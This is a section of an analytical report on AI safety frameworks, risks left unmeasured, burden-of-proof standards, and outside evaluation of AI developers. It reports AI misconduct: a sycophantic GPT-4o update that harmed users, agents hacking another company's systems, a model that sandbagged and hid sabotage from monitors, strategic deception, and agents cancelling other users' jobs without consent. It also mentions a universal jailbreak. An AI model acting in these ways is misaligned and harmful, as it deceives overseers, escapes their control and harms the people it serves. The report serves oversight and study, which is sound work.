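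The measurability criterion also gives developers a reason to delay inventing tests, much as TSCA gave chemical makers a reason not to run them. If OpenAI found a good way to measure autonomous replication, it would expect to move that risk to the tracked list, and might then have to delay models or pay for new safeguards. OpenAI has promised to invest in such tests, and there is no evidence that it has held any back. But the framework sets no deadline for developing them, so the company can leave an area in the Research Category indefinitely without breaking its own rules.

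## What happened to AI risks outside the tracked list

Since 2023, researchers have found ways to measure some of the risks that safety frameworks left out, and companies have dealt with others under separate policies. People noticed some risks only after they had done harm, and have never measured others.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have challenged them. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

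The problem began in training, when OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

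OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update.

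The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because OpenAI relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and testing.

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy but did not, and nothing in its release process required it to. Its rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, mentions a 2023 study of sycophancy by Anthropic and lists two public sets of test questions.

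Within two days of the release, users' reactions and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. In April it had released the model despite testers' doubts because no data backed them up. Under the new rule, such doubts could be enough to stop a launch.

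Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has followed this rule. Georgetown Law reported in July 2025 that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. If staff have since blocked a model because it felt wrong, the public might never hear of it, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Neither of the company's two safety frameworks has a category for sycophancy. The promise therefore depends on OpenAI's ordinary release process, which outsiders know less about.

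### Reported harm and later measurements

Users posted conversations in which ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea and supported a decision to stop taking medication. Georgetown Law summarises more serious cases from a New York Times investigation. In one, ChatGPT reportedly encouraged a man's suspicion that he was living in a false reality and told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication. In another, a man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia became romantically involved with the chatbot and died after charging at police officers with a knife.

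These accounts come from users and journalists. A transcript can show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether the person would have come to harm without it, and Georgetown Law does not link the most serious cases to the April update. OpenAI has conceded only that the update was sycophantic, that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health, and that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

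A year later, Anthropic measured how often its chatbot, Claude, was sycophantic in real use. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and removed repeat users, which left about 639,000. Researchers used an automatic classifier to find roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. They used a second classifier to check whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position under pressure and praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

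| Conversations asking for guidance | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All | 9% |
| About relationships | 25% |
| About spirituality | 38% |

Relationships made up 12% of these conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones:

0.12 × 0.25 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 0.33.

Claude was also more likely to give in when people argued with it. The rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% in the rest.

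Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations about relationships, using the patterns that had caused trouble. To test these models, researchers had them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that much else had changed between the two models, so it cannot say how much the new training contributed. The percentages are also based on another Claude model's judgments, and staff checked only a small number of these by hand.

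These figures describe what Claude wrote, not its effect on the people who read it. A separate Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations came closer to measuring that effect. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, it identified rare cases in which Claude undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. Those people at first rated the conversations positively, so user ratings would be a poor way to find this harm too.

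### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's list and returns

OpenAI had never tracked sycophancy, but it did track persuasion in its first framework, published in December 2023. OpenAI worried that a model could make persuasive content almost free to produce, and defined four levels:

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is |
|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source |
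| High | Like the work of somebody able to change opinion across a whole country |
| Critical | Enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

For 16 months, OpenAI's stated policy was not to deploy a model that still rated High for persuasion after the company had added safeguards, and not to continue developing one that still rated Critical.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked list because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category either, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the one big change that was unacceptable. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

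OpenAI made this change ten days before it finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The old category would probably not have stopped that release, because it measured how well a model could change people's minds, and a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what they already think.

The subject returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", in the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI wrote to meet EU and Californian rules. The category includes influence operations and election interference. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger, which staff review when they decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes no tiers for manipulation, so it has not said how manipulative a model would have to be before the company withheld it.

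OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better against manipulation than testing before release. This is partly right, because the success of an influence operation depends on who runs it, how many accounts they control and whether people believe them, and testing the model alone can't measure any of these. But monitoring can only detect a campaign that has already started. The danger of a cyberattack also depends heavily on the attacker, yet OpenAI both tests its models for that risk and monitors their use.

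### Google's experiments with volunteers

Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion. Google DeepMind (2025) set a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change both beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations where this could lead to severe harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the threshold as covering models so persuasive that they could change users' beliefs.

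OpenAI's criteria can keep harm that develops slowly off its tracked list, whereas Google includes manipulation in its framework but considers its slower pace a reason not to require the most costly security measures.

To test its Gemini 3 Pro model against the threshold, Google recruited 610 people in the UK through an online platform. Some talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them of a position and had a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Researchers recorded people's views before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate money.

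Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the chatbot had more effect than the flashcards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing people's minds. Google concluded that the model had not come near the threshold.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger set of experiments at Google on the same model, with nine studies and 10,101 participants in the UK, the United States and India. About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others each had a conversation of at least five exchanges with a chatbot that had a hidden goal. The chatbot had instructions not to deceive or invent facts with about half of them, and to use specific manipulative techniques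 with the rest.

| Topic | What participants had to decide | Effect of the chatbot compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | How to divide a sum between two invented investment funds | Strongest |
| Public policy | Whether to support a national policy | Weaker |
| Health | Which of two invented food supplements to prefer | Weakest |

In the health studies, the chatbot without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about health may have made it dull to talk to. The cards also worked unusually well in those studies, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other customers.

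On public policy, the chatbot instructed to be manipulative used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the chatbot without those instructions, but the two were about equally good at changing people's minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. A developer can easily have a computer count manipulative phrases in transcripts, but these results suggest that the count would poorly predict how many people the model would sway.

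The experiments are also a limited test of Google's threshold. They measure any change of mind, including one prompted by a good argument. Researchers cannot ethically cause participants serious harm, so they have to guess how willingness to give up a small bonus relates to harm on a severe scale. Participants in India mostly responded differently from those in Britain and America, so a result from one country may not hold in another.

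An effect too small to detect in an experiment could still matter across a whole population. If 10 million people discussed an election with a chatbot and it changed the vote of one in 200, it would change 50,000 votes. In a study where 400 people talked to the chatbot, it would change about two votes, which researchers could not distinguish from chance. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that studying conversations with individuals only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or societies.

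Despite these limits, Google has shown that a developer can measure a good part of the hazard from persuasion. A better test would not put persuasion back on OpenAI's tracked list, because it would not change the company's definition of severe harm.

### Misconduct by AI agents

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy". A model could reach the Critical level if it could keep itself running, copy itself and cover its own costs with minimal instructions. In 2025 OpenAI split up this category, keeping self-improvement on the tracked list and moving the rest to Research Categories.

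In 2026 both OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed incidents of misconduct by AI agents. These incidents are evidence that such misconduct is a real problem, but not of how common it is. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents carried out and how many incidents went unnoticed. The agents that hide their actions best would be the least likely to appear in the reports.

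A company can respond to an incident without a threshold. OpenAI slowed down partly because of the Hugging Face incident, but its Preparedness Framework does not require such a response for a Research Category. As written, the Frontier Governance Framework goes further, defining loss of control to include acts by a model that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them.

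In Google's tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges that required it to understand its own situation and 1 of 4 that required stealth. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind judged this tendency very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation.

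That argument was reasonable for Gemini 3 Pro, but it relied on the model's lack of skill, so it wouldn't apply to a more capable model with the same tendency. At the time, Google had no explicit criteria for deciding whether this kind of risk was acceptable. It added some in April 2026, along with its Tracked level for misalignment.

### Harm from groups of agents

When Kasirzadeh warned about combinations of models in 2024, simulators of their interactions were still hypothetical. Researchers have since tested small groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which attackers combined two individually safe models to carry out harmful tasks that neither could do reliably alone. The paper itself studies teams of agents that nobody is trying to misuse.

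In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so it needed to catch 27. Even a program that made no unnecessary treatments would cost, on average,

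(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445.

The agents had to choose between safety and savings because they could not achieve both. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point.

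In another task, agents built a program to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the job. They tested the finished program less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and they were less likely to fix the problem when they did discover it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task.

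The best remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

A gap in safety means that the team chose differently from the single agent, and developers mostly test single agents. The team's choice isn't necessarily a mistake, because a team that catches fewer cases also saves money. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

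People may also send their own agents to compete for something everybody wants. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 simulated scenarios, comparing a single coordinator that served everyone with groups of agents that each served one person.

One setting was a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. When information about a patient arrived over several calls, a coordinator succeeded 92.6% of the time with GPT-5.6-sol, while separate agents succeeded 56.9% of the time. With Claude Opus 5, the success rates were 84.6% and 70.2%.

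In another setting, researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget. As the group grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some other models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without their consent. Episodes with this interference usually had better overall results, so a test that measured only the group's total output would have rewarded it.

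Paliskara and colleagues measured performance, not safety, although an urgent patient who misses an appointment may well come to harm. Better instructions solved much of the problem at the clinic. With firm rules about booking, the Opus 5 agents' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. But the remedies differed by setting, so a developer would have to know where its agents would meet.

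Both studies used simulations and reported results for one model at a time. They do not cover what happens when large numbers of agents from different developers interact in ordinary use.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Most of these risks had more than one outcome:

| Risk | What happened | What remains largely unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | People noticed it after release, and developers then began to measure it | Its effects on users' health and decisions |
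| Persuasion | OpenAI moved it to other policies, while Google developed tests | Campaigns aimed at whole societies |
| Misconduct by agents | OpenAI left much of it for research, and incidents came to light in 2026 | How often it happens |
| Harm from groups of agents | Researchers measured it in small simulated groups | Interactions between many developers' agents |

These cases are not a random sample, because a harm is less likely to become known if it builds up slowly, if the people harmed are satisfied customers, or if it happens inside a company. The sycophancy in the GPT-4o update was obvious within days because the flattery was crude and people could post examples of it. Georgetown Law cites experts who expect subtler sycophancy that would be harder to detect. OpenAI also published an unusually detailed account of its mistake, which another company might not have done.

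This selection can lead observers to overestimate how often omitted risks cause harm and to underestimate how many do. Suppose developers leave 20 risks out of their frameworks. Twelve never cause harm, four cause harm that people notice, and four cause harm that nobody traces to AI. An observer would know of only the four noticed cases and might conclude that leaving a risk out always leads to harm, although it did so in only 8 of the 20. The observer would also miss half of the harmful cases.

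For chemicals, the National Research Council avoided this problem by drawing substances at random from a list. There is no complete list of AI risks, but OpenAI's Research Categories are a start, because the company named them in 2025 without knowing how those risks would turn out. Researchers could follow each of them, and persuasion as well, whether or not anything went wrong, though they would still miss risks that nobody had thought to list.

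## Who has to prove what before an AI model is released

Developers often cannot tell from tests for a dangerous ability whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so they need a default rule. Under a rule-out standard, stronger safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model has not reached the threshold. Under the opposite rule, the safeguards apply only once someone shows that it has.

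Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that raises novices' success rate on a laboratory task by 20 percentage points. In an invented trial, 10 out of 50 novices succeed without the model and 16 out of 50 succeed with it, a difference of 12 points. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the margin of error is

1.96 × √[(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) + (0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 50)] ≈ 0.17,

or 17 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight hindrance to a gain of 29 points. A rule-out standard requires the safeguards here, and the opposite rule does not. If the success rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 230 people in each group to rule out a 20-point gain. The rule-out standard gives it a reason to run that larger trial, provided that the trial costs less than the safeguards.

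### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic applied a rule-out standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stricter safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic had decided that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not need these safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It could not reach the same conclusion about Opus 4, so it applied ASL-3 without establishing that the model had passed the threshold.

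According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons. This comparison gave the company some evidence of danger, but it doesn't show how much closer a novice would come to a working weapon.

Under ASL-3, separate programs called classifiers monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous information about weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. It introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, including a limit on how fast data can leave its secure computers. Because a model is a very large file, this limit means a thief would need a long time to copy it and would be easier to catch.

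These safeguards use a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic called them provisional and said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The company itself judged whether its evidence met its burden of proof, and concluded that it had ruled out the need for the next level up, ASL-4, but not for ASL-3.

### What OpenAI did about Astra

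OpenAI's Preparedness Framework imposes duties once a model "reaches" a threshold, but the company acted on Astra before it was sure the model had reached one. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

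OpenAI told Axios that it would slow development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It based this decision on a few days of preliminary tests and the opinions of experts. It also expanded its monitoring, paused insecure work on the model, moved tests into isolated environments, and restricted the model's access to networks and tools.

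The monitoring also has a rule-out standard. OpenAI requires staff to respond when the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Further tests supported the precaution. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When experts tested Astra on a hardened web browser, it found unknown flaws and used them to run commands on the computer running the browser. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

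By then the company had restarted its largest training run, on 28 August. Before releasing Astra on 3 September, it had to decide whether its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test around the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents had broken into another company's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. With its usual safeguards turned off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did.

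OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model Astra, when pushed to evade the company's monitors, could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI released Astra anyway, but at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The company said that it had mostly seen this evasion when it told the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

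OpenAI therefore treated doubt about Astra's abilities as a reason to restrict the model, but did not treat doubt about its monitors as a reason to withhold it. The framework does not specify how certain the company must be that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI could settle this in its planned revision of the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

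### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tied safeguards to capability thresholds. The company hoped that crossing a threshold would also produce evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. In February 2026 it replaced much of this system, partly because the evidence proved so unclear.

Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high either, because a model can answer questions about biology without being able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people carry out real experiments, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long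 that developers have released more powerful models by the time the studies finish.

Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 despite the ambiguity, but found it harder to convince anyone else to add them because of it. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, and the cost of the safeguards that its higher levels would require. It had been able to afford ASL-3, but the research organisation RAND considers its own top security standard, meant to keep out the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible", and expects that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

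A rule-out standard is much easier to keep when the safeguards put little burden on the company. If they might require the company to stop development while its competitors continue, it has a strong reason to find that its model is below the threshold. GovAI reports that Anthropic recognised this problem in its old policy and gave it as another reason for the change.

The February version kept the ASL-3 protections but changed most of the promises about what would come after them:

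| Subject | Earlier policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that fall short | Anthropic would pause, with an exception if competitors were not taking similar measures | No promise to pause |
| Future safeguards | Levels set out for two steps beyond current abilities | Commitments for the next step only, with stronger measures recommended to the whole industry |
| Models able to do a junior researcher's work | Anthropic would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such duty, though the company recommends a strong argument at a higher threshold |
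| Public reporting | Mostly reports on individual models | A Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and a Roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic grades its own progress on the Roadmap and says the goals are not binding. One goal is to find an automated way of attacking its own systems that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. The Risk Reports explain why the company decided to go ahead with a model, and can cover models that only its staff use.

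### Supporters and critics of the change

GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. Under the old exception, Anthropic could also have avoided a pause by arguing that its model added little to the risk from competitors' models, whether or not that was true. Williams and Freund welcomed the Risk Reports and a new promise to match a competitor's better safeguards when the cost is similar.

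They still had serious objections. Because of the promise to pause, releasing a dangerous model would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and a report that admits to a high risk would attract less attention than a broken promise. Some people lost trust in the company because it had let them believe that the promise was firmer than it was. Other developers might cite the change to justify weakening their own policies, without publishing anything comparable. Williams and Freund argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

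For risks that are hard to measure, losing the requirement for an affirmative case may matter more than losing the pause. Anthropic had to argue in that case that a model's risks were acceptable, so missing evidence would have weakened its argument. Anthropic can make the same argument in a Risk Report, but it can also report that the evidence is inconclusive and still release the model.

### The burden of proof in law

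None of the main rules in Europe and the United States formally requires a developer to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. They differ in what they require instead:

| Rule or proposal | Who produces the evidence | Who judges it | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer, then the European Commission | The developer must allow a safety margin, and cannot go ahead unless it judges the risk acceptable |
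| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer, though the state can sue if it breaks its own framework | The developer can release the model unless its framework forbids this |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer, under the eye of a state office | As in California |
| US voluntary testing framework | The developer provides the model and the government tests it | The federal government | No published rule |
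| White House accord | The developer and outside auditors | The developer and its auditors | No published rule |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers and evaluators, but the government must prove its case to block a model | A court | The government cannot block the model |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a rule-out standard. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the duties remain if the European Commission finds the argument too weak.

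Developers can show they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and assess any they find. A risk can therefore bring legal duties even if no safety framework lists it. But the developer is the first to decide whether an unnamed risk is serious enough to count, and may have little evidence on which to base that decision.

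The developer also sets its own limits for acceptable risk. OpenAI has not yet described any levels of danger for manipulation, although the Code names that risk. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time of release, but do not have to wait for its approval. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaching these duties. It can also evaluate a model itself, but it can demand new safeguards based on that evaluation only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern". As under REACH, the burden of proof starts with the company and moves to the authorities after the product is on sale.

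California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law covers only catastrophes with certain causes, such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control, so developers have no duty under it to assess slower social harms.

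California can enforce whatever the developer has written in its framework, so a vague framework creates a weak duty. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document, separate from their main safety policy, to meet their legal obligations. A change to the main policy, such as Anthropic's in February, does not automatically change what California can enforce.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state dropped this ban when it amended the act to resemble California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

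### Voluntary rules in Washington

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers let the federal government test their best models for up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licence, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system exists in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

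The government can therefore restrict a model without persuading anyone outside the administration. In November, officials were still keeping the details of its AI testing framework from the public, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell which risks the government tests for, or whether an unclear result counts for or against the developer.

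The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and leading AI companies signed on 29 September, covers companies' internal checks. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so companies may choose auditors before they know exactly what to have them check.

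Anthropic has circulated a bill that would put the burden of proof on the government. Under the draft that leaked in October, officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws because it was too imprecise.

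A court hearing would protect developers from sudden orders like the one Anthropic received in June, but it would make it very hard for officials to act on unmeasured risks. Without an accepted test, they would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was likely, let alone imminent, and the developer would hold most of the relevant information.

### Who checks the developers' evidence

OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally done so twice. He added that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, so missing evidence did sometimes count against release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that wants stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. The campaign also doubts that OpenAI's nonprofit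 oversees the company independently enough.

Government testers can run out of time or access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a method that gets around the model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix in its own testing. The institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

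Private evaluators have often worked under terms that let the developer control what they publish. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies could remove non-public information about themselves or withdraw. METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

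METR had more access when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR still depended on Anthropic to supply the material.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies because testing a finished model misses too much. A model can do harm while only staff are using it. The danger may also depend on how well the company monitors its systems, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose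 much earlier in development.

### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these staff to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

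OpenAI followed in November with four groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has access only to what it needs for an agreed task. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups publish independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, which should help readers judge how much weight to give its findings.

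Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. Transluce will examine how well those tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Such a review is particularly useful for risks that are hard to measure, because it may show that a test is bad. An evaluator who only repeated the bad test would get the same reassuring result as the developer.

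Critics say these arrangements fall short of what the companies promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but praised OpenAI's choice of assessors and welcomed the investigations because the company had allowed them voluntarily.

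In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects more strongly. Writing before METR's staff moved in, Gyges argued that METR had too few people, had only the authority Anthropic chose to give it, and was too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff.

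METR has less authority than bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can tell the public that Anthropic's evidence is inconclusive, but Anthropic still decides whether to release the model. Even so, the right to publish without a veto is an improvement on the terms METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer would find it harder to describe a risk as low if a group with access to the same evidence could publicly disagree.

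Evaluators also need money, and much of it may come from the companies they evaluate. In September Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

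## How far the chemical record applies to AI

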